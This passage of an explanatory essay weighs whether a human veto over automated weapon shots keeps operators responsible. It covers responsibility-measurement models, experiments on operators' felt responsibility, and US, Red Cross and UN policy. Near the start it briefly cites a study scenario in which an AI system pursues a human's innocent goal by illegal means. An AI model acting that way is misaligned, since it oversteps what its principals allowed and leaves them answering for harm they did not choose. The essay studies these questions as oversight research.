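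Another recent experiment suggests that a machine's choice of means can reduce the blame people receive. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human set an innocent goal and an AI system pursued it by illegal means. Participants rated the AI system above the human for both causing the harm and deserving blame. An operator with a veto is less like that human, who had asked for something harmless, than like the nurse, who was there to catch the system's mistakes. The operator therefore probably should not count on being excused.

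### The nearest study of operators' own feelings

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) came closer to asking operators themselves in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*. In a simulated pandemic with too few beds for everyone, seven health professionals had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. Patients who waited too long grew sicker.

The professionals first worked alone and then with three kinds of computer assistance, always in the same order. With the first kind, the computer gave advice and the professionals made every decision. With the second, it decided the routine cases and passed the moral dilemmas to the professionals, who could overrule this division of work. With the third, it decided every case using values the professionals had given in a questionnaire, and they could only watch.

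Agreement with the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" averaged 4.58 out of 5 when the computer gave advice and 4.16 when it handled some of the cases. After watching the computer decide everything, the professionals said they did not feel responsible for its decisions. All of them disliked being unable to overrule it.

The drop from 4.58 to 4.16 is consistent with a veto weakening felt responsibility, but it is weak evidence. One person missed the second kind of assistance because of a technical fault, so the lower average comes from six people. By then they had also had more practice, and they had fewer patients of their own to decide about. With advice alone, the computer did not propose actions that would take effect once approved, so the study did not strictly compare approval with veto. Van der Waa and colleagues intended the ratings mainly as a starting point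 for interviews.

In the interviews, the professionals differed in how they used their power to overrule the computer. Most felt they had to keep watching the computer's patients as well as their own, because each bed it filled was one they could no longer use. Two relied on the computer because it seemed to follow the values they had given it. An average rating could hide a similar split among air-defence operators.

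### An experiment that would fill the gap

A direct test would keep the task, the display, the machine's accuracy and the time limit the same, and change only what happens if the operator does nothing. Participants could play air-defence operators who see a series of tracks that the machine has selected for engagement. In either mode, any shot would launch at the end of the countdown, so that participants always waited equally long to see the result.

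However, approval and veto differ in both the default outcome and the meaning of pressing the button. A study with four groups would separate these effects.

| | No response means no shot | No response means a shot |
|---|---|---|
| One button | "Fire" (approval) | "Stop" (veto) |
| Two buttons | "Fire" or "Stop" | "Fire" or "Stop" |

With two buttons, operators who decide in time do the same thing whether the machine fires or holds fire by default. If a veto lowers felt responsibility only with one button, the likely reason is that letting a shot happen feels different from ordering it. If it also does so with two buttons, knowing that the machine would have fired anyway is probably enough to lower it.

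The comparison must also account for the different mix of wrong shots that each mode produces. In the example of 100 tracks, the operator examined and misjudged all 0.6 wrong shots under approval, but under veto examined and misjudged only 0.6 of the 2.6 and never examined the other 2. Suppose operators in both modes rate their responsibility at 80 out of 100 for a shot they misjudged and 40 for one they never examined. The average rating per wrong shot would be 80 under approval and about 49 under veto. A researcher could mistake this difference for a large moral buffer, even though the mode had not changed how responsible operators felt for either kind of shot.

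One solution is to show every participant the same critical track late in the session, with enough time to examine it. Its speed, height and missing transponder reply would suggest a missile, so nearly everyone would let the shot go ahead, but it would turn out to be a friendly aircraft. Participants would rate how responsible they felt for their decision before learning the result, and for the shot afterwards. The analysis of the first rating should include everyone, even those who stopped the shot, because dropping them could make the groups differ for reasons unrelated to the mode.

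Researchers should ask participants separately whether they felt they had caused the shot, whether they felt morally responsible, how guilty they felt, and how much blame they expected from others. The computer would record which data participants opened on every track and for how long, to show whether those who felt less responsible also checked less. Onlookers could then watch recordings of the same decisions and rate how much they blamed the operators. If operators with a veto felt less responsible than those who approved, but onlookers blamed them just as much, that would be direct evidence of the mismatch.

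A study needs about 78 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations between them, and nearly 400 in each to detect a difference of 0.2. Few armed forces could spare that many trained operators, so researchers might have to start with civilians and repeat the critical comparison with a smaller military group. They should also test both a long countdown and a short one, because a veto that operators have no time to use may feel very different from one they choose not to use.

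If Cummings is right, the veto group will feel less responsible than the approval group and check fewer tracks. Automation bias would be a better explanation than a moral buffer if the veto group checked fewer tracks but felt just as responsible. If they felt less responsible but checked just as carefully, there would be a moral buffer, but it would not make the weapon more dangerous.

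## How much a supervising operator contributes to the outcome

An operator with a veto who reports feeling less responsible could be right. If the machine classifies nearly every track correctly and the operator rarely overrules it, most of the shots would have been fired without the operator. To test whether the feeling is accurate, researchers need a measure of how much the operator contributes. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018).

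### Entropy and the operator's share

The model uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about a result before you learn it, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 98% of the time has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, because you can nearly always guess the result. For an outcome *Z* whose possible values *z* occur with probabilities *p*(*z*), the entropy is:

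*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Douer and Meyer define the human's share of responsibility for the outcome as:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁…*Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the system's final action, such as firing or holding fire. *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements of *m* features of the track, such as its speed and height. *Y*ₐ is the machine's analysis, the probability it assigns to each thing the track could be, and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The top line is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once the variables after the bar are known. Besides the machine's variables, the human is the model's only source of randomness, so the remaining uncertainty must come from the human.

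When a weapon's machine only recommends firing or holding fire, the formula reduces to *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*), where *Y* is the recommendation. The share is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the outcome and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome.

Suppose the machine recommends fire on half of all tracks. The operator blocks 2% of those recommendations at random and never fires without one. When the machine recommends holding fire, the outcome is certain. When it recommends fire, the weapon fires 98% of the time, so the uncertainty is 0.141 bits. The average across all tracks is 0.071 bits. Someone who didn't know the recommendations would see the weapon fire at 49% of tracks, an uncertainty of almost exactly 1 bit. The operator's share of that uncertainty is therefore about 7%.

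| Machine recommends fire on | Operator blocks | Uncertainty left (bits) | Uncertainty in the outcome (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tracks | 2% | 0.071 | 1.000 | 7% |
| 50% of tracks | 20% | 0.361 | 0.971 | 37% |
| 5% of tracks | 2% | 0.007 | 0.282 | 2.5% |
| All tracks | 2% | 0.141 | 0.141 | 100% |

The share is not the proportion of outcomes that the operator changed. In the first row the operator changed only 1% of them.

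The share also doesn't measure whether the operator's changes were good. If a system recommends firing on 500 of 1,000 tracks and 10 of those recommendations are mistakes, an operator who blocks exactly those 10 has a share of 7%. An operator who blocks 100 recommendations at random has a share of 37%, but on average stops only 2 of the mistakes, along with 98 shots at real threats.

The last two rows of the table show that the share also depends on which tracks one counts. An operator who blocks 2% of recommendations has a share of 7% if the machine recommended shooting only half the tracks in the data, and 100% if it recommended shooting all of them. In the second case the machine gives the same advice every time, so all the variation comes from the operator. Anyone comparing two weapons by this measure would have to count tracks the same way for both.

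### When a sensible operator contributes little

Douer and Meyer use the model mainly to predict how much a rational operator would contribute. They describe how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects by their sensitivity, which is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, in standard deviations.

In Douer and Meyer's example, 20% of objects are targets, and the human and the machine have independent information and put the same value on each kind of error. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's share in determining the outcome falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as sensitive, the share is close to zero, even though the human makes the final decision on every shot. This is why they call demands to keep a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile".

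The operator's share can rise again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how bad each error is. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement raises the operator's share from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%, because the operator has good reason to overrule advice based on different priorities. A designer could therefore increase the operator's share by making the machine fire too readily, but this would hardly improve human control.

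### Approval and veto can get the same score

Douer and Meyer apply the 2018 model to both approval and veto, and treat them as identical except that the operator must act to let a shot go ahead under approval but not under veto. An operator who withholds approval from 2% of recommendations and one who vetoes the same 2% each have a share of 7%. The measure therefore can't capture a moral difference, if there is one, between ordering a wrong shot and letting it happen. It also can't show whether omission bias is a mistake.

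Douer and Meyer reach this result by leaving out time, and the scores under veto and approval diverge when operators are too busy to respond. Suppose the operator in the example of 100 tracks, who assesses only 60% of nominations, works with a machine that nominates half of all tracks. The operator's share would be about 8% under veto and 57% under approval. Most of the increase comes from nominated tracks that the approving operator never looked at. The weapon doesn't fire at these tracks even though the machine recommended it, so the operator's inattention counts as a contribution.

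An operator who approves everything has a share of zero. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, repeat an example of an operator who sits in an isolated room and authorises fire whenever a light comes on. In one sense this operator causes every shot, because no weapon would fire if the room were empty. But the model measures only how much the operator affects which shots happen, and here the light alone determines that.

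### A moral buffer or an accurate sense of small influence

Operators may report low responsibility because a moral buffer makes them feel detached however much their decisions matter, or because they have correctly noticed that they rarely change the outcome. In Faas and colleagues' experiment, participants who could select only one action almost never refused it, so their low responsibility ratings may have been partly accurate.

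The two explanations call for different remedies. A display that makes the people in an aircraft seem more real might weaken a buffer, but it would not increase an operator's small contribution, and it could leave operators feeling guilty about shots they had no good way to prevent. Giving operators their own source of information would let them contribute more, and those with an accurate sense of their influence should then feel more responsible.

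A drop in felt responsibility suggests a buffer if only the display has changed and operators are still making the same decisions. If the drop matches a decline in their contribution as the machine improves, operators are probably judging their situation correctly.

Feeling buffered from responsibility can also reduce how much an operator contributes. Operators who feel that the machine carries the responsibility may stop checking tracks, and will then be right to think that they change very little. Researchers therefore need to compare what operators do both with what they feel and with what a careful operator would do in the same position.

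### Calculated, measured and felt contributions

Douer and Meyer made both comparisons in their 2019 experiments. Participants played quality inspectors in a factory, deciding from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A light turned red if an automated system classified the item as defective and green if not. Each participant made 100 decisions with each of two systems, and the researchers calculated shares from the last 50 with each.

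In the first experiment, half of the 60 students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart (a sensitivity of 2.3) and half saw harder ones (a sensitivity of 1). Everyone used both a good system (2.3) and a poor one (1). In the second experiment, 30 students saw the harder rectangles and used two good systems. One of these was set to flag items very readily, and about half of its red lights were false alarms.

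| Human | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Poor | Good (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor | Good, but flags readily | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculated share is what a perfectly rational person would contribute, and the measured share comes from participants' actual choices. The model predicted the order of the results well, including the rise in the last row. Across the six averages, measured shares correlated at 0.98 with calculated shares and at 0.94 with felt contributions. People therefore judged fairly accurately when they were contributing more or less, at least on average and with immediate feedback after every decision.

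The large gaps are in the two rows where a poor judge used a good system. These participants contributed more than three times as much as they should have, because they overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, the participants and the system together performed at the equivalent of a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so the participants would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. This is the opposite of what Cummings fears, although these were students sorting rectangles, and tired soldiers at the end of a quiet watch might behave differently.

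The researchers calculated felt contribution from three statements about reliance on the system, such as "I used the indications from the classification system to select an action", and reversed the scores where necessary. Nobody could come to harm in the task, and participants never said how morally responsible they felt. The results therefore show that people can judge their influence, but they don't show that people's moral feelings follow it.

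Participants' sense of their contribution also depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. A weapon operator who has heard that the machine is excellent might therefore feel unimportant while still making decisions that matter.

### How people judge someone else's contribution

The same students rated whether "a human remains responsible" when using each system, and gave lower ratings for the good one. After rescaling the scores, Douer and Meyer concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. But rescaling removes any overall difference between the two sets of ratings, so it can't show whether people hold others more responsible than themselves. The unscaled ratings were higher for another person in every case, for example 4.3 against 2.5 when a poor judge used a good system. That comparison is also unreliable, because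 the question about another person was about remaining responsible, while the questions about oneself were about relying on a machine.

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) studied 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair did the harder version of the rectangle task while the other sat behind and watched, and both answered the same questions. The students doing the task had a measured share of 81% with the poor system, compared with a calculated share of 69%, and a measured share of 49% with the good system, compared with a calculated share of 12%.

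| Rating of the active student's contribution (1 to 7) | Poor system | Good system |
|---|---|---|
| By the active student | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| By the observer | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers' ratings differed less between the two systems than active students' ratings did, though they were not higher overall. So observers seem to have made too little allowance for how much the good system was doing. Active students also said they had relied much more on the good system than on the other, whereas observers thought the students had relied on it only slightly more. Someone investigating a shootdown, who has not watched hundreds of earlier decisions, might well make even less allowance for the machine.

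Managers at an Israeli cheese factory seem to have contributed very little to the outcome. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert that tells the control room a milk container is empty and needs cleaning. About once a month, the sensor on one of the 30 containers fails and triggers a false alert, and an operator who obeys it pumps detergent into the milk.

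Alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator suspects a mistake, the container is empty about 99.8% of the time. Obeying such an alert costs an average of about 11 shekels in ruined milk, whereas climbing up to check costs about 748 in lost production. The rational policy is therefore always to obey, which makes the operator's share in the outcome zero.

The researchers then described a case to five employees in which an operator obeys a false alert and ruins 2,000 litres of milk, in a container that the absent shift manager had filled half an hour earlier. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, finance chief, quality manager and production worker held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another story, the operator checks an alert that turns out to be true, and three of the five still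 held him responsible for the delay.

Douer and colleagues compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. They also call the answers anecdotal. The supervisor's specific complaint was that the operator should have called the shift manager, an option the calculation leaves out. A call costs much less than climbing a ladder, but the factory gets roughly 3,900 alerts for every false one, so calling about every alert would save money only if each call cost less than about 1.3 shekels. Unlike the operator, the managers knew which alert was false.

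### When one veto matters more than the average

An average share can make an important decision look trivial. Suppose a system recommends firing on half of all tracks, and the operator vetoes one of 1,000 such recommendations, saving an airliner full of passengers. The operator's average share over that period is 0.6%, even though the veto determined whether the passengers lived.

Douer and Meyer acknowledge in the 2019 paper that their measures do not deal with "a specific single past event", because one event has no distribution from which to calculate an entropy. The 2018 paper discusses a rival measure that does apply to single events. It scores a person's responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to other people's actions, that would make that person's choice decisive. An operator whose veto saves the airliner scores 1. If stopping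 a shot required two people to press a button and neither did, each would score 1/2. Douer and Meyer think this measure is of little use to designers, who need to know how a system will perform on average. The measure also treats approval and veto alike, since an operator who could have prevented a wrong shot scores 1 whether they pressed "approve" or did nothing.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added two measures of their own for single events. The first is the human's share of the information behind the decision:

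*D*(all, machine) / [*D*(all, machine) + *D*(all, own)]

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. "All" means the probabilities based on everything the person knew, "machine" those based only on the machine's information, and "own" those based only on what the person observed. The second measure, how reasonable the action was, equals *e* raised to the power of (the chosen action's expected payoff minus the best available payoff), so the best action scores 1 and much worse ones score close to 0.

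In one worked case, a system reports a signal, which in air defence would be a real threat. The probability of a signal is 72% based on the system's report alone, 1% based on the person's own observation alone, and 8% when the two are combined. The person rejects the warning, and the signal turns out to be real. The person's share of the information that led to this bad outcome is 79%, but the decision scores 1 for reasonableness because it was right given what they knew.

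Keeping those two judgements apart is useful for an inquiry, but investigators need to interpret the reasonableness score carefully because it depends on the unit used to count payoffs. An action one point worse than the best scores 0.37, but the same action scores less than 0.0001 if payoffs are counted in tenths of a point.

An operator's contribution is even harder to assess when the operator has a veto and doesn't use it. Douer and Meyer give the human no share of the responsibility if the system alone decided and acted, as when a car brakes by itself, and apply their two measures only if the human chose the action. When a veto countdown runs out, an inquiry must first establish whether the operator looked at the track and let the shot go or never saw it, and the two measures can't be used to determine that.

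### Causal and moral responsibility

Douer and Meyer's model measures only causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral responsibility, legal liability and "role responsibility", the duties a person must answer for. An operator may have a duty to prevent every wrong shot but influence hardly any of them. They warn that blaming the operator in that case could lead to unjustified legal liability and needless self-blame.

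Studies don't always separate an operator's causal share in an outcome from whether he did his job. The dairy study treats the managers' ratings as too high because they exceeded a causal share of zero, but the managers were asked only how responsible the operator was for the losses. They may have been judging whether he had done his job, and a low causal share doesn't make that judgement wrong.

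A low share can itself be a failure of duty. Two operators might both let every recommended shot go ahead, and so have a share of zero. The first supervises a machine so accurate that no sensible person would overrule it. The second has data on the screen that would expose one mistaken track in five, but never looks at it. Neither influenced which shots the weapon fired, but the second could have done so by checking the data.

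## Rules and proposals for weapons that fire unless stopped

Cummings's argument concerns what operators feel, but people who write rules for weapons mostly ask whether a limited time to veto a shot gives a human enough control. Their answers range from an unqualified no to a yes for most missile defences. Few of their reasons depend on how responsible the operator feels, so most would hold even if nobody found evidence of a moral buffer.

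### Sharkey's five levels

The roboticist Noel Sharkey answers no in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He wrote the guide for diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and it sorts weapons into five levels of human control.

| Sharkey's level | Who selects and who attacks | Sharkey's verdict | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | 1 |
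| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | 5 |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto | Unacceptable | 6 |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable | 7 to 10 |

The veto is level 4 on Sharkey's scale but level 6 on the ten-level scale. Mixing up the two can cause serious misunderstandings, because "level 5" means the operator must approve the action on the ten-level scale but means no human involvement on Sharkey's.

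Most of Sharkey's reasons are about error. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, invent intentions, tend to believe what they are told and ignore missing evidence. They might see people loading muckrakes onto a truck and conclude that they are loading rifles. Deliberate reasoning could correct the mistake, but it needs time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it. Sharkey therefore thinks that a short veto period would reinforce automation bias and "leave no room for doubt or deliberation".

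This is a good argument against haste, but it applies equally to an operator who has ten seconds to approve. Sharkey rejects approval as well as the veto. He cites an experiment by Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who approved the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

Only one of Sharkey's reasons applies to the veto alone. The law of war requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. If the operator is still in doubt when time runs out, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed does, which Sharkey thinks undermines the legal presumption. The argument is strongest for weapons aimed at people. An incoming missile is not a civilian, although an unidentified aircraft might be carrying some.

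His only wartime example is the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. He attributes them to the need to veto quickly, but that explanation fits neither well.

None of these reasons is about felt responsibility. Sharkey comes closest to it in his list of necessary conditions for control, which includes "active cognitive participation in the attack". The operator must also understand the target area, be able to notice changes, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly. Someone who met all five conditions would find it hard to deny responsibility for the result. But a ship's crew can't meet them if it has five seconds before a missile is too close to intercept, and Sharkey makes no exception for missile defence. Applied strictly, his conditions would bar that crew from using its fastest weapons.

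### Miller's three kinds of veto

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), who is not the Miller of the delegation scheme, also prefers approval. He thinks commanders ought to use a weapon that needs approval if it can do the job in the conditions at hand. He accepts that some attacks are too fast or too large for approval, and that relying on a veto may then be morally permissible. He would prohibit weapons that nobody can override once they are active.

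His veto weapons select a target, wait for a set delay and attack unless a human overrides them. He describes three situations, which differ in how much the human can judge. (Miller calls two of them "in-the-loop" in places, but by his own definitions all three are on-the-loop.)

| Situation | Time and information | What the human can usefully decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge each target | Enough for a reasonably reliable judgement every time | Whether to stop each selection and each attack |
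| Mass attack | Too many attackers to judge one by one | Whether to start the response, and whether to halt it |
| Lone attacker near civilians | Too little for a reliable judgement | Very little; the override works, but using it is a guess |

When the operator has time to judge each target, the case is close to a veto with ample time, where it hardly matters whether the weapon fires or holds fire if the operator does nothing. Miller requires both time and information, so a minute spent looking at a wrong symbol would not be enough.

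Miller's example of a mass attack is a large force of crewed enemy fighters in an area without civilians. The human must be able to stop the whole response, especially as it begins, but does not have to judge each aircraft. People can sometimes do this, as the Patriot commanders did when they held fire after fifteen ballistic missiles appeared on their screen at once. Miller admits that the machine might still mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's, and one friendly aircraft among many real attackers would be much harder to save by stopping the whole response.

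The lone attacker is the hardest case. Miller supposes that firing will probably harm civilians nearby and that the machine is probably wrong about the target. But if the machine is right and nobody fires, the loss of civilian life will be massive. In an invented example, firing always stops the attacker but kills 20 bystanders, while a real attacker who got through would kill 1,000 people. Firing would then lead to fewer deaths on average if the chance that the attacker is real exceeded 2%. An operator can't tell 1% from 5% in a few seconds, so somebody would have to estimate that chance before switching the weapon on. Miller calls the choice a dilemma rather than reducing it to this calculation, and says the answer, if there is one, could vary from one setting to another.

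A lone supersonic missile heading for a warship on the open sea fits none of the three situations. The crew has no time to judge it, there is only one attacker, and there are no civilians nearby. Miller would presumably find a veto easier to accept here than near civilians, since a wrong shot would usually hit nothing that matters. The gap is surprising because this is the threat for which navies most need automatic fire.

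Miller also sets conditions for the override. The operator must be able to shut the weapon down and to take over by hand, even if the weapon then performs much worse. Shutting it down must also leave the force no worse off than if it had never switched on machine control. That last condition is hard to meet in the middle of an attack. A crew with 52 seconds to deal with a missile might manage by hand from the start, but a crew that takes over with 5 seconds left has lost most of that time.

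### Joint responsibility

Miller argues that people are still responsible when a machine selects the target. In his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does a part to reach a shared end. Each is then responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the result. In his example, an analyst concludes from drone footage that a man is planting a bomb, and an operator relies on this conclusion and fires. Both are morally responsible for the killing. Miller thinks software that replaced the analyst couldn't take on the analyst's share of the responsibility, because machines don't understand moral reasons.

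With a veto weapon, the commanders who jointly decide to deploy it are responsible for what it does, including its mistakes. The operator, and perhaps the commander, is also responsible for failing to override it when they should have, or for overriding it when they shouldn't have. Operators aren't excused because they pressed nothing. But where nobody could judge the target reliably, as with the lone attacker, Miller attributes the outcome to the commanders who chose to use the weapon.

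This is clearer than most answers about who is accountable, and it fits the Gettysburg inquiry, which faulted people for failing to stop a shot as well as for ordering one. It leaves open how responsible each person will feel. If Cummings is right that people offload responsibility onto a group, telling six officers that they are jointly responsible could make each of them feel less responsible. Miller's remedy is for armed forces to write these duties into people's roles and punish those who neglect them, with heavier penalties for commanders. The law might even hold a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome that its members jointly produced.

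### Strict control with listed exceptions

Some scholars of law and ethics propose leaving less to commanders. A human would have to choose the target (Sharkey's level 1 or 2) unless states had agreed internationally on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works.

An operator's approval could be enough for a planned attack on a known target, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It might also be enough for weapons used against people in a desert or at sea, well away from civilians, since the operator could still check whether someone was wounded or surrendering. A veto could be enough only for weapons used solely to defend against objects such as shells and missiles. Weapons that learn, move in swarms or circle for hours looking for targets would normally need stricter control, because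 their behaviour is harder to predict.

The proposal gives the human three jobs: catching the machine's errors, being someone a court can hold responsible, and making sure that a moral agent decides whether people live or die. Given enough time, an operator with a veto can do the first and, at least formally, the second. A veto is poorly suited to the third, because an operator who never looked at the track has decided nothing about it. Limiting the veto to objects is meant to avoid that problem.

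An exception based on what a weapon is supposed to shoot at doesn't protect people who are misidentified as targets. Patriot and Aegis were defending against missiles, but their victims were in aircraft that the system or its crew had misidentified. The exception would also need a condition about where friendly and civilian aircraft are flying, which the "where" part of the rule could include.

Supporters also argue that automation bias is worse when people can only override the machine, but the few experiments that compare approval with veto don't establish this. Every exception to the rule needs international agreement, so a ship's gun in automatic mode would break the rule until states agreed to permit it.

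### Limits set in advance

A rival view is that nobody needs to watch each attack if a commander has set tight enough limits beforehand. The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. On this view, if the commander knows what the weapon will attack, where and for how long, and can foresee the likely results, he or she is responsible for those results, much like a captain who enables a firing rule.

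Limiting how long a weapon stays active can greatly reduce errors. Suppose that friendly aircraft cross a defended area at random, once every ten hours on average, and that the weapon can't recognise them. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), which is 59% if the weapon is active for nine hours and 1.7% if it is active for ten minutes. If the commander knows which ten minutes matter, the shorter period prevents far more errors than the operator's veto in the example of 100 tracks, which catches 48% of the machine's mistakes.

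The commander often won't know what will be near the target when the weapon strikes. Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that searches for enemy radars and crashes into them, can circle for up to nine hours, long enough for an enemy to move a radar next to a hospital. A commander who foresaw that possibility would be responsible for the risk, and one who could not have foreseen it would have an excuse. Limits set in advance therefore preserve responsibility best when the setting is stable and the period is short. When the limits are loose, a person who might have noticed a change is no longer watching.

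The two approaches also work well together. Under US policy, the Pentagon must have sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within a period and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further operator input. Such a weapon can fire within those limits unless someone stops it, but once it reaches them, it holds fire unless someone tells it to continue.

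### The US directive on supervised weapons

The current text of Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does not require a human to approve each shot. When the Pentagon issued the text, one of its officials, Michael Horowitz, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

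The directive treats approval and veto differently in its review requirements. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Works only by approval, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised, for local defence against objects in sudden or mass attacks | No |
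| Operator-supervised, for other lethal uses | Yes |
| No supervision, for lethal uses | Yes |

A weapon that can switch between requiring approval and firing automatically counts as autonomous for this purpose. The exemption for local defence covers weapons that defend staffed bases, crewed ships and vehicles, and deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. It exempts them only from senior review. The department must still test these weapons, put them through its ordinary approval process and follow the rules on human judgement.

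This exemption is awkward because it applies to "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave an operator the least time to use a veto. Supervision can't do much to justify the exemption when a missile is five seconds away. The sensible justification is that holding fire is very dangerous and the weapon only shoots at objects.

Supervision under the directive also requires less than a veto over every shot. It covers weapons designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which could be after the first missile has launched. On the Gettysburg, an order to stop at that point could have spared only the second jet. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene.

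Its interface rules may help operators more. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules address the kind of confusion that probably led to the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 revision of the directive as the most recent, but the text may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

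Much of the argument about the update concerns definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update rather than an overhaul. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's categories, depending on their mode. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the force. This would matter for the veto because an army could require approval at the launcher but let a program's target list stand unless somebody objected.

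Congress may add requirements. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate. They would also need a fail-safe for manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how they selected targets. The bill refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", but as the Arms Control Association describes it, a veto would seem to be enough for most weapons. The draft would, however, ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

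The records could be the most useful part for anyone studying responsibility. Investigators could use them to find out whether an operator had opened a track's data before a countdown ended, which nobody could establish for the Patriot battalion whose recorders weren't working. The draft would also create a central store of data on failures and near misses.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest by treaty. The restrictions would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and would keep such weapons away from civilians. Humans would also have to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

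This position combines limits set in advance with a veto, and is stricter than either alone. A ship's defence against missiles could probably satisfy it in open water, but a weapon that hunted for soldiers could not, however long its operator had to stop it. The word "timely" is difficult because an engineer may consider an override timely if it works before impact, while an operator who has not yet understood the track can only use it blindly. Miller's requirement of sufficient time *and* sufficient information is more precise, and a treaty could use it.

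The ICRC's statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states on 18 November that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that week. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

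There is still no international rule on whether a veto is enough. In 2019, the same states endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but supporters of approval and supporters of veto can both accept that principle. Any treaty would also have to define the weapons it covers, and international forums have no agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon counts a weapon with a veto as autonomous, but Miller reserves the word for weapons that nobody can override. A ban on "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover automatic missile defences under the Pentagon's definition but not under Miller's.

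### Questions that make operators look

Designers can try to make a veto more useful by having operators answer a question about the track before they let a shot go ahead. A question about altitude might have exposed the error on the Vincennes, where the crew's consoles showed the airliner climbing. On the Gettysburg, a better question would have been whether the friend-or-foe equipment was working. Operators would probably soon start confirming a general prompt such as "Are you sure?" without thinking about it.

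Questions take time, which can make them harmful under a veto. In the example of 100 tracks, the operator assesses 60 and catches 80% of the mistakes among them. Suppose questions raise the share caught to 95% but slow the operator down to 40 tracks.

| Arrangement | Wrong shots expected | Real threats left unengaged |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 2.6 | 0 |
| Veto with questions | 3.1 | 0 |
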